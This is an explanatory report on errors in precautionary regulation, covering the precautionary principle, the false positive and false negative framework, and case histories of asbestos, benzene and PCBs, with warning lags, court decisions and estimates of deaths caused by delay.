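# Early Warnings Heeded and Ignored: The Evidence on Errors in Precautionary Regulation

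## Early warnings, precaution and the two kinds of regulatory error

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before scientists have settled whether it is harmful. Governments have applied it to products including food additives, pesticides, growth hormones for cattle and genetically modified crops, and they can make two kinds of error. They can leave a dangerous product in use for decades after someone has warned of the danger, or they can restrict a product that turns out to be harmless, so that people lose its benefits and pay for the restriction. Both errors have happened, but scholars and campaigners disagree about how often, how serious the consequences were, and what governments should infer when another product comes under suspicion.

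An early warning is the first credible, recorded evidence or reasoned argument that an activity may cause serious harm. The warning lag is the number of years between that warning and the first effective restriction. Both depend on judgement, because people can disagree about which report was the first credible one. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, the Agency's director dated the signal for action on CFCs (synthetic gases that damage the ozone layer) to 1974, but acknowledged that some people see important clues before then. Choosing an earlier date for the warning lengthens the lag by the same number of years.

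### Hazard, exposure, risk and latency

Regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A hazard is anything that can do harm. Exposure is the contact that people or ecosystems have with it. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is, given that exposure. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, illustrated the distinction in an 1898 observation about asbestos, which the European Environment Agency reprints. She described the hazard when she noted that the dust particles were sharp and jagged like glass under the microscope. She also described exposure, noting that where the dust rose and hung in the air of a workroom, its effects had proved injurious. Asbestos that sheds no dust has the same hazard but much less risk, so a regulator can reduce the risk either by controlling the dust or by banning the mineral.

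The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Union's guidance on the subject, divides risk assessment into four steps. Assessors identify the agent that may do harm, determine how severe the harm is and how it varies with the dose, estimate how likely people are to be exposed to it, and combine these findings into an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. Data can be missing at any step, and assessors often fill the gaps with cautious assumptions, such as a safety factor in an acceptable daily intake. The Commission acknowledged that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk but gives some assurance against underestimating it. It distinguished this practice from the precautionary principle, which officials apply when they must decide what to do and the assessment cannot give an answer. Officials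 who make a cautious decision based on an already cautious assessment therefore add caution a second time.

Latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of harm, makes the causal link hard to prove while exposure is going on. It also delays the visible benefit of acting until long after the politicians who acted have gone. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. Around that time, according to figures cited by the European Environment Agency, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and western Europe could expect another 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers over the following 35 years. The ban came too late to prevent these deaths and cancers because they resulted from past exposure. The European Commission concluded that a delayed risk can be reduced only at the time of exposure, "that is to say immediately".

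Whether an action counts as precaution also depends on how much is known about the hazard. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case histories, David Gee reserves "prevention" for hazards whose effects and probabilities are known, such as asbestos from 1930. By this definition, the British asbestos ban of 1998 was very late prevention. "Precaution" covers plausible harms whose probability is unknown. One of his examples is antibiotics in animal feed, where scientists had grounds from 1965 to expect resistance in humans and the European Union banned the use of antibiotics as growth promoters in 1999. Gee distinguishes this uncertainty from ignorance, where no one suspects the specific harm, as with CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974.

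### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before the science is settled. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, reviewed several versions and found that they have different implications, so refuting the most demanding version does not refute the mildest.

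The European Environment Agency traces the explicit idea of precaution to German environmental policy in the 1970s and the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, of the Clean Air Act of 1974. The idea then spread through agreements on marine pollution. In 1990 the states around the North Sea promised action on persistent toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Opponents have read this as permission to act without any evidence. The European Environment Agency replies that the sentence waives only *proof* of a causal link and still presupposes some plausible evidence of one. That is a fair reading of the grammar, but the ministers set no minimum level of evidence, and the sentence is easy to misread.

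Three later texts set out the main positions. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers, activists and officials met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States, and agreed on a much stronger statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The European Commission published its communication in 2000, partly to guide its own decisions and partly to stop member states from using precaution as disguised trade protection.

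Principle 15 obliges governments to do less than it seems to. States "shall" apply the precautionary approach, but only according to their capabilities, and the principle rules out just one reason for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. A government that waits because the remedy is too expensive has not breached it. The Wingspread group wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken" whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment. They did not limit this to serious or irreversible harm, and they wanted a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors". The European Commission left politicians to decide whether to act. Once scientists have identified a possible harm and found that the data cannot settle it, officials have to respond, but "the decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right". Funding research or informing the public also counts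 as a precautionary response. The European Court of Justice was equally permissive in its 1998 ruling on the export ban on British beef, imposed to limit the spread of mad cow disease. It held that European institutions "may" take protective measures before the full reality of a risk is apparent.

The texts differ more sharply over the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce the evidence and who loses if there is none. Principle 15 doesn't address it. The Wingspread group placed the burden on the proponent of an activity, and the Science and Environmental Health Network explained that those responsible "must vouch for its harmlessness". The European Commission pointed out that many countries already do this for classes of product they presume dangerous, such as drugs, pesticides and food additives, where a company has to do the scientific work before it may sell. For other products, users,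 consumer groups or public authorities may have to show that there is a danger. The Commission wrote that a regulator may shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, "but this cannot be made a general rule".

How strict a reversed burden of proof is depends on the standard of proof producers must meet. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by the evidence that they cause cancer, had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If every producer had to meet that standard, almost no products would be approved. The Wingspread statement sets no standard, so it is compatible both with the safety testing that drug companies already do and with a near halt on new products.

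The Rio text refers to costs through the word "cost-effective", which the climate convention of the same year explains as securing benefits at the lowest possible cost. A measure can meet that test even if its goal is not worth the cost. The Wingspread statement does not mention costs. It calls for examining the full range of alternatives, including no action, and participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. The European Commission went furthest towards weighing costs against benefits. It required regulators to compare the likely consequences of action and inaction in the short and long term, with an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible, while giving the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. It also ruled out aiming at zero risk and asked regulators to re-examine their measures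 as new data came in.

None of the three texts specifies how much evidence is enough. The European Environment Agency placed some legal phrases on its own scale, with the Commission's "reasonable grounds for concern" between 33 and 65 per cent and the "scientific suspicion of risk" in Sweden's 1973 chemicals law between 10 and 33 per cent. These figures are illustrations and appear in neither text. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that the evidence required should depend on the consequences of a mistake. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked or give up cigarettes. Decision theorists express the same idea as an action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting has a lower expected loss than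 waiting.

### The two-by-two table of errors

A regulator who receives an unproven warning can act on it or not, and the hazard may or may not be real, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The hazard is real | The hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator acts in time** | True positive: a warning rightly heeded | Regulatory false positive: a restriction with nothing to protect against |
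| **The regulator does not act, or acts late** | False negative: a warning wrongly ignored | True negative: an alarm rightly left alone |

The European Environment Agency illustrates the choice with John Snow, the London doctor who in 1854 recommended removing the handle of the Broad Street water pump during a cholera epidemic. Five years earlier he had published some evidence, well short of proof, of a correlation between polluted water and the disease. If he was wrong, removing the handle would leave "angry and inconvenienced citizens". If he was right and nobody acted, people would go on drinking water contaminated with sewage. He was right, so the pump was a true positive. It was also an unusually easy case, because acting wrongly would have done much less harm than failing to act. Wrongly banning an effective drug or a useful pesticide can do much more harm than wrongly closing a pump.

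Real cases fit the table less neatly than the pump does. In the left-hand column, a government that bans a substance forty years after the warning has acted, but by convention the case still counts as a false negative because the action came late. The right-hand column is harder to apply because somebody has to establish that a harm did not exist. Hansen and Tickner call a measure a regulatory false positive only if later evidence gives at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. If the evidence shows neither harm nor safety with high confidence, the case is unresolved and belongs in no cell. Some such threshold is needed, even if a reader may suspect that this one favours Tickner's side, since he had taken part in the Wingspread conference. The absence of evidence of harm is often just the absence of research, and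 without a threshold anyone could declare a hazard imaginary as soon as people stopped studying it.

The definition does leave out the over-regulation of minor risks. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) describes critics as worried about this as well as about the regulation of risks that do not exist. A very expensive rule against a small but real danger is a true positive in the table, even if it does more harm than good. Counting the cases in each cell cannot reveal that error, so somebody has to estimate what the rule cost and what it saved.

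A scientific false positive occurs when a study finds an effect that does not exist. It becomes a regulatory false positive only if a government then restricts the activity. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The scare was enormous, but Hansen and Tickner found no regulatory action against the vaccine. They classify the case as an unregulated alarm, along with the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Both are false alarms, meaning public warnings that proved wrong, whether or not a regulator acted. A false alarm can do damage without government action, since companies may withdraw a product for fear of liability, and a count of regulatory false positives will not include that damage.

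Studies can also miss a real effect. Bradford Hill complained that researchers far too often deduce "no difference" from "no significance", treating a result that is not statistically significant as evidence that two groups are the same. This kind of scientific false negative can lead to a regulatory one, in which a reassured regulator fails to act on a real hazard. But regulators also fail to act when the science is good. In the European Environment Agency's case histories, a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

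The dispute over precaution is largely about which error is more common and which does more harm: failing to regulate a real hazard (a false negative) or restricting something harmless (a false positive). Defenders of the principle point to asbestos, leaded petrol and other hazards that governments tolerated for decades, and rely mainly on the European Environment Agency's case collections. Critics point to fears that proved unfounded, collected in catalogues such as *Facts Versus Fears* (1998), which has some 25 cases. They argue that wide use of the principle would multiply needless restrictions and deprive people of the economic and health benefits of whatever is restricted. While preparing its 2001 volume, in which all the case studies were false negatives, the Agency invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, and they pointed it to *Facts Versus Fears*.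 The editors then asked for the half dozen strongest cases, but those who had recommended the book did not take up the offer. The episode embarrassed the critics but did little to settle the question, because the editors were judging the cases for a book about warnings that governments had ignored.

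## Case histories: asbestos and benzene in the workplace

A researcher in Sweden reported blood disease in benzene workers in 1897, and a British factory inspector reported lung damage in asbestos workers a year later. In the 1980s, governments were still arguing over how far to restrict both substances. Most of the early dates come from the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, which includes both histories.

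### Asbestos up to the British rules of 1931

Mining of chrysotile, the white variety of the heat-resistant, fibrous mineral asbestos, began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In the 1898 report that described the jagged dust, Lucy Deane also mentioned confirmed cases of lung injury that doctors attributed to asbestos work. She had no death rates, and she wrote that inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to compile them for any one factory. Policymakers and politicians received her observations in an annual volume, and no one disputed them or followed them up. At this stage a regulator had grounds to require ventilation and survey workers' health, but hardly to impose a ban.

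In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but added that, from what he heard, factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. Nobody tried to trace the nine other workers Murray's patient had described, though the British committee could have done so at very little cost.

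The Factory Department pressed for exhaust ventilation in dusty processes after new evidence from workers and from experiments on rats in 1910 and 1911, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence for anything more. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. These refusals show that people with money at stake took the danger seriously, but they don't prove that a government should have banned asbestos, because an insurer loses little by wrongly turning away a customer.

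The first strong evidence that asbestos harmed workers came from a survey the government ordered after a run of deaths and case reports in the 1920s. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 asbestos workers and published their results in 1930. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. It affected 66 per cent of those with 20 years or more in the job and none of those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because the survey covered only current workers and so missed anyone who had become too ill to continue.

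The government acted within a year, and its 1931 rules on dust control, medical surveillance and compensation were the first of their kind in the world. But they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out insulation workers and other users, who later proved to be at greater risk. The authorities also brought just two prosecutions under the rules between 1931 and 1968. Enforcing the rules better and applying them more widely would not have required new scientific evidence.

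### Asbestos cancers and the effect of latency

From the mid-1930s, doctors reported lung cancer in people with asbestosis. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge thought that about 12 per cent of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and the German government made lung cancer combined with asbestosis a compensable disease in 1943.

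In 1953, the British asbestos company Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. He followed 113 men who had spent at least 20 years in the dusty areas. Based on national death rates, he expected 15.4 deaths and found 39. He expected 0.8 deaths from lung cancer and found 11. The company's directors tried to suppress the results, which Doll published in 1955. The British government took another 30 years to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

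Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is normally very rare and usually kills within a year. In 1960 the pathologist Wagner and his colleagues published 47 cases from the asbestos mining areas of South Africa and found earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of them. Many of these people had never worked with the mineral, so factory rules could not protect them. Some had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, yet the numerical dust limit the British government introduced in 1969 did not take mesothelioma or lung cancer into account.

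The long latency of asbestos diseases hid the size of the harm in each generation of workers. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after first exposure and mesothelioma about 40 years after. By the time doctors could count the deaths from a given level of dust, factories had reduced the dust, and the industry could reply that the deaths reflected conditions that no longer existed. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years. Murray had made a version of it in 1906. In 1964 a study of the Rochdale workers by the company's doctor and others supported the view that the specific hazards to life might "have been completely eliminated".

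Investigators could also judge a job safe when its workers had not been exposed long enough to develop disease. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, a history of American asbestos policy, describes a wartime survey of four naval shipyards. The investigators found three cases of asbestosis among pipe coverers, all in men with heavy exposure, and concluded that the job was safe below a recommended dust level. But most of the workers had been exposed for less than five years. Merewether and Price had found no asbestosis in workers with under four years' service, so the shipyard investigators should have expected very few cases whether or not the recommended level was safe.

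Substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s, and many American oil refineries had insulated with mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s. But asbestos protected buildings from fire and lined car brakes, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Governments could have restricted the uses that had substitutes without settling that argument. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 that the government expected between 1969 and 2030.

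France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain adopted a ban on all forms in 1998, which took effect in 1999, and a European Union ban gave the remaining member states until 2005 to comply. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

People are still dying from exposures that took place before the bans. The European Environment Agency expected British mesothelioma deaths to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. Imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, so if the same interval holds there, deaths will peak between about 2025 and 2035. For the United States, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports a figure of 40,000 asbestos deaths a year in its account of warnings from the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group that was suing for a stricter rule at the time. An independent estimate would be stronger evidence.

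### The American chrysotile rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban in 1991, according to *Asbestos at Fifth Circuit* (2026), a post on a workers' compensation blog. The court held that the EPA had not produced substantial evidence and had not adequately considered less burdensome alternatives. Congress gave the EPA new authority in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned several remaining uses of chrysotile, including diaphragms for making chlorine, sheet gaskets in chemical plants and some brake products.

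Like its predecessor, the rule was challenged in court. Industry associations argued that it went too far, while a union and public health groups argued that it left some workers without interim protection and did not cover other types and uses of asbestos. In February 2025 the court paused the case so that the EPA's new leadership could review the rule, and in June the EPA announced that it would rewrite parts of it, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The agency dropped that plan a month later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

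On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the EPA's asbestos rule. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that no challenger had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles them to sue. The rule remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride, so a better-prepared challenger might have succeeded.

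### Benzene from 1897 to the 1977 cohort study

The rubber, shoe and printing industries used benzene heavily as a solvent, and it is also a component of petrol. It damages the bone marrow, where the body makes blood cells. A Swedish report of 1897 described four women in a raincoat factory with aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow makes too few blood cells. In 1926 Greenburg and colleagues surveyed 12 American plants and found abnormally low white cell counts in 32 per cent of the workers, at exposures of 90 parts per million (ppm) and above. Greenburg recommended replacing benzene with other solvents and moving workers away from it when their blood counts dropped by a quarter.

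Latency doesn't explain why so little happened next, because blood counts could fall within a few months of first exposure, as *Leukemia and Benzene*, a review of the medical evidence, points out. Leukaemia took years to appear and was harder to link to benzene. Doctors published the first leukaemia case in 1928, in a pharmaceutical worker whose employer rotated people out of the job every month because of the danger. In 1938 Penati and Vigliani in Turin reported ten leukaemias and 60 cases of aplastic anaemia over a decade. A year later American researchers reported 89 poisonings and three leukaemias, with one poisoning at below 25 ppm and another at 10 ppm.

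In 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, recommended a benzene limit of 100 ppm. It lowered the figure to 50 ppm in 1947 and 35 ppm in 1948. In September 1948 the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, published *API Toxicological Review Benzene* (1948), which Philip Drinker's group at Harvard had prepared. The review concluded that the only absolutely safe exposure was zero, because some workers fell ill beside others whose blood stayed normal, but it recommended a limit of 50 ppm or less.

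The statement that only zero exposure was "absolutely safe" is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than campaigners can make it sound, because regulators apply a less strict test to most industrial chemicals, and a limit of zero would have meant giving up benzene as a solvent. The 50 ppm figure is harder to defend, since it was five times the level at which researchers had reported a poisoning nine years earlier. A regulator in 1948 could have set a binding limit below 10 ppm or required substitutes where they existed. Instead, benzene use grew. Turkish shoemakers switched to benzene glues in 1961, partly because they were cheaper, and an epidemic of leukaemia and aplastic anaemia followed.

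Until the 1970s, the evidence that benzene causes leukaemia came mainly from individual patients. In *Leukemia in Benzene Workers* (1977), Infante, Wagoner and colleagues followed 748 white men who had worked with benzene in the 1940s at two Ohio sites that made Pliofilm, a rubber food wrap. They could trace only about 75 per cent of the men and counted the rest as alive, which biased the result towards no effect. Even so, they found seven leukaemia deaths, against 1.38 expected from national rates. All seven were myeloid or monocytic leukaemias, for which the risk was about ten times normal. They judged from the surviving records that exposures had generally stayed below the limits recommended at the time.

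### The 1980 benzene decision and the deaths from delay

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, responded within months. Its policy was to limit exposure to any carcinogen to the lowest feasible level, so it issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm to replace the existing 10 ppm. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the emergency limit, and a judicial stay kept it from taking effect. OSHA issued a permanent version in 1978, but the Fifth Circuit, which later threw out the asbestos ban, held it invalid. According to the Supreme Court's account, the Fifth Circuit found that OSHA had no power to demand "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs".

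The Supreme Court upheld the result in July 1980. Justice Stevens's lead opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, which two justices joined in full and a third in part, held that proof that benzene causes cancer at high exposures was not enough to justify the new limit. OSHA first had to show that workers faced a significant risk and that the change would reduce it, using numerical estimates where possible. The opinion said that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might count as significant, but a one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would not. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the decision, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), described the evidence of harm at 10 ppm as "sketchy at best".

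The justices had identified a real gap in the evidence. The recommended limits fell from 100 ppm to 10 ppm during the Pliofilm workers' careers, so a study of men whose exposures were mostly below those limits could not show the effects of exposure between 1 and 10 ppm. But the decision also placed the burden of filling that gap on OSHA, and workers were still exposed to benzene while it tried. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, this time with a numerical risk assessment. It estimated that exposure to even 1 ppm over a working lifetime would cause ten leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

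Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated how many deaths resulted from the delay in regulating benzene. They used exposure figures for 238,000 workers in seven occupational groups, of whom about 9,600 were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm and another 370 to more. They combined these with the relation between dose and leukaemia in three epidemiological studies, assuming that a smaller or shorter exposure causes proportionately fewer deaths. On that basis, exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. In 1988, Infante and DiStasio had separately estimated 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

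The upper end of the range is about sixteen times the lower, and even the lower end depends on the assumption of proportionality. *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk from benzene* (1989) challenged the exposure figures behind such calculations. Workers' blood counts from the 1940s were consistent with much higher benzene levels than researchers had originally published, and the risk seemed to rise out of proportion to the dose, possibly with a threshold. If that is right, exposures between 1 and 10 ppm did less harm than a proportional calculation implies. Later studies of Chinese workers, however, found raised rates of blood cancers at average exposures of around 1 ppm. The delay probably killed people, but nobody can say precisely how many.

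### How the start date changes the warning lag

Calculations of the warning lag for asbestos and benzene give very different answers, even though they use the same set of dates from the case histories.

| Harm and restriction | First suspicion | First strong evidence | Lag from suspicion | Lag from strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis, to the British rules of 1931 | 1898 | 1930 | 33 years | 1 year |
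| Asbestosis, to the British ban of 1999 | 1898 | 1930 | 101 years | 69 years |
| Asbestos lung cancer, to the British ban of 1999 | 1935 | 1955 | 64 years | 44 years |
| Benzene blood disease, to the US limit of 1987 | 1897 | 1926 | 90 years | 61 years |
| Benzene leukaemia, to the US limit of 1987 | 1928 | 1977 | 59 years | 10 years |

The length of a regulatory delay depends on which events mark its start and end. Using accurate dates, a critic could say that Britain took 101 years to deal with asbestos, and a defender could say that it acted one year after the first proper survey. If the 10 ppm limit that American regulators adopted in 1971 counts as the first effective restriction on benzene, it came six years before the strong evidence on leukaemia.

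The best start date for judging a delay depends on which measure the regulator failed to take. Deane's observations justified ventilation and a health survey, so 1898 is a fair start date for those. A total ban would have needed evidence that dust controls could not make asbestos safe, so the mesothelioma findings of 1960 are a better start date for the ban. The British delay is then 39 years, which is still very long.

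### What the archives can and cannot establish

Historians can use reports, letters and company files to establish who received a warning, what they did with it and which alternatives they had. This evidence is strongest when it was written before anyone knew the outcome, because it then offers some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed". He was also looking back, but over a much shorter period, and before Doll or Wagner had published on the cancers asbestos causes.

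The surviving files can be misleading. At one of the Pliofilm sites, the company had removed the records of workers who died in several years before 1950, so a later analysis that began in 1940 understated the danger. The people who write the histories may also have a stake in them. Infante, who wrote the benzene chapter in the European Environment Agency's collection, led the 1977 study and co-wrote one of the estimates of deaths from delay. David Gee, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had visited asbestos plants as a union safety adviser. Their experience gave them knowledge outsiders lack, but their judgements of motive warrant more careful checking than their dates.

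Even a complete archive wouldn't show how many lives an earlier restriction would have saved. To estimate that, researchers need a model of what employers and workers would have done instead, as in the Dutch calculation. The archive also wouldn't show how often warnings like Deane's turn out to be right, because historians chose asbestos and benzene for harm that was already notorious. Estimating that rate requires data on warnings that proved wrong.

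## Case histories: PCBs and diethylstilbestrol

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oils and waxes that manufacturers used mainly in electrical equipment. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women. PCBs stay in the environment long after production stops, and DES turned out to have no benefit in pregnancy to offset its risks. Both facts affect how early a regulator should act.

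### PCBs in the factory, 1929 to 1937

Mass production of PCBs began in 1929. The oils insulate well and withstand heat, and they replaced products that were bulkier and caught fire more easily. Manufacturers later added them to paints, sealants, plastics and carbonless copy paper. According to the European Environment Agency, whose 2001 collection covers both PCBs and diethylstilbestrol, world output excluding the Soviet Union and China was 1.5 million tonnes between 1929 and 1988.

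In 1936 several workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York developed chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease. Three workers died, and autopsies on two of them showed severe liver damage. The company called in Cecil Drinker, a Harvard researcher, who found similar liver damage in rats. He presented his results in 1937 to Halowax, General Electric, health officials and Monsanto, the American producer of PCBs. The president of Halowax ended the meeting by stressing the "necessity of not creating mob hysteria" among the workmen.

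The Agency's chapter overstates the case when it concludes that precaution in the 1930s would have prevented the whole toxic legacy of PCBs. The Halowax workers had also handled related chemicals called chlorinated naphthalenes, and the evidence concerned heavy exposure in factories. It justified dust and vapour controls, medical checks and more animal tests, but nothing in it suggested that PCBs would turn up in wildlife. A total ban would also have meant going back to more flammable equipment.

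### Jensen's eagles and the Yusho poisoning

In 1966 Søren Jensen was studying the pesticide DDT in Swedish wildlife when he found unknown molecules in the muscle of white-tailed sea eagles. Levels were much higher in the eagles than in fish from the same areas, so he concluded that living tissue did not easily break the substance down. Even boiling it in concentrated sulphuric acid had no effect. Jensen needed two more years to identify the molecules as PCBs, and in 1969 he published findings of high concentrations in a large share of Baltic Sea animals.

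In 1968, some 1,800 people in Japan consumed rice oil contaminated with PCBs, which had apparently leaked from a heating pipe in the factory. They developed chloracne, severe headaches and chronic bronchitis, and two of the 11 babies born to women who had been pregnant at the time were stillborn. The illness became known as Yusho. Scientists argued over whether PCBs or their breakdown products had caused it, because heating PCBs can produce highly toxic compounds called dibenzofurans. Yusho was therefore strong evidence that swallowing heated PCBs was harmful, but weaker evidence that traces of PCBs in fish were.

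Monsanto publicly denied that PCBs were highly toxic, calling the claim "simply not true". In an internal plan of 1969, the company acknowledged contamination across North America and parts of Europe, and warned that ending production would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar". The Agency took both quotations from a hostile 1998 history of the industry, to which the companies replied.

### The first restrictions

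Sweden banned "open" uses of PCBs, such as paints and sealants, in 1972. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, required its members to do the same for new products in 1973. Neither restricted "closed" uses such as transformers, probably because replacing PCBs there looked too difficult and expensive. The US Congress went further in 1976 with a law that first confined PCBs to totally enclosed uses and then prohibited their manufacture. Production ended in Britain in 1978 and in the United States in 1979, but continued in parts of eastern Europe until the mid-1980s.

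Sweden acted 35 years after Drinker's meeting but only six years after Jensen first saw the unknown molecules, which was quick compared with the response to asbestos. Governments were much slower to deal with the PCBs already in use. Sweden did not ban old equipment containing them until 1995, and a 1996 European Union directive set a 2010 deadline for phasing them out.

### Why persistence made delay costly

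PCBs break down very slowly, so they remain in the environment long after releases stop. If a factory releases one tonne of a chemical every year and half of whatever is present breaks down each year, the amount in the environment never exceeds two tonnes, and almost all of it disappears within a decade of the factory's closing. If none breaks down, which is much closer to the case of PCBs, forty years of releases leave forty tonnes, and closing the factory removes none of it. In 1987, fourteen years after its first decision, the OECD acknowledged that controls had not produced "a clear and consistent downward trend" in environmental levels.

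PCBs become more concentrated as they move up the food chain because animals store them in fat, and predators accumulate what their prey had stored. The mixture also changes, because animals can retain some of the more toxic forms and lose others. Mink that ate contaminated fish from the Great Lakes suffered liver and reproductive damage comparable to that of mink fed three times as much of a commercial PCB mixture. Tests on the commercial product therefore understated the danger of PCB residues in food.

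Once PCBs have dispersed, most of them cannot be recovered. The Rhine carried them into Rotterdam harbour on fine silt, and the Dutch used the dredged sediment to reclaim land, which contaminated the country with about 5,000 kg of PCBs a year. In the 1980s some governments advised people to eat less contaminated fish and mothers to limit breast-feeding. Critics objected that fish and breast milk are good for health, so these remaining ways to reduce exposure carried hazards of their own.

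The amount of harm done by low levels of PCBs is less certain. Among children whose mothers had eaten a lot of fish from Lake Michigan, those with higher exposure before birth had lower IQ scores at age 11 and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. Such studies cannot rule out every other difference between families as a cause. The suggestion in the Agency's chapter that PCBs could account for a substantial part of children's behavioural problems and respiratory diseases is conjecture.

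Persistence is a reason to restrict a chemical early, although it doesn't show that the chemical is harmful. A government can lift a needless restriction but can't recall a persistent pollutant. On that argument, Jensen's findings justified restricting open uses of PCBs before anyone had settled how toxic the residues were. But a rule against every persistent chemical would sacrifice many useful products, because the stability that makes a chemical persist can also make it useful, as it did with PCBs.

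Allowing PCBs in closed uses such as transformers was a reasonable compromise in 1972, but transformers rust and leak, and people dump them. In January 1999, between 8 and 50 litres of PCBs and dibenzofurans, probably from illegally discarded transformers, got into Belgian chicken feed. The authorities noticed the contamination only because the dose was high enough to make chicks swell.

### The Stockholm Convention and the remaining stock

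The Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on persistent pollutants, sets two deadlines for PCBs. Harte (2024) explained on behalf of the treaty's secretariat, in *Towards the 2025 and 2028 targets on PCB elimination*, that countries had to identify, label and remove equipment containing PCBs by 2025 and must manage the waste safely by 2028. In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers environmental talks, reported that both goals "seem out of reach". The United Nations Environment Programme considered only 30 per cent of countries to be on track.

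No reliable global total of PCBs exists, because few governments know how much they have. Harte had complained two years earlier, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), that reporting rates were low and only a few countries had submitted complete inventories of PCB waste. PCBs in old paint, caulk and cable sheaths are especially easy to miss. A presentation for UNITAR, the United Nations' training institute, records a later decision urging governments to look for them.

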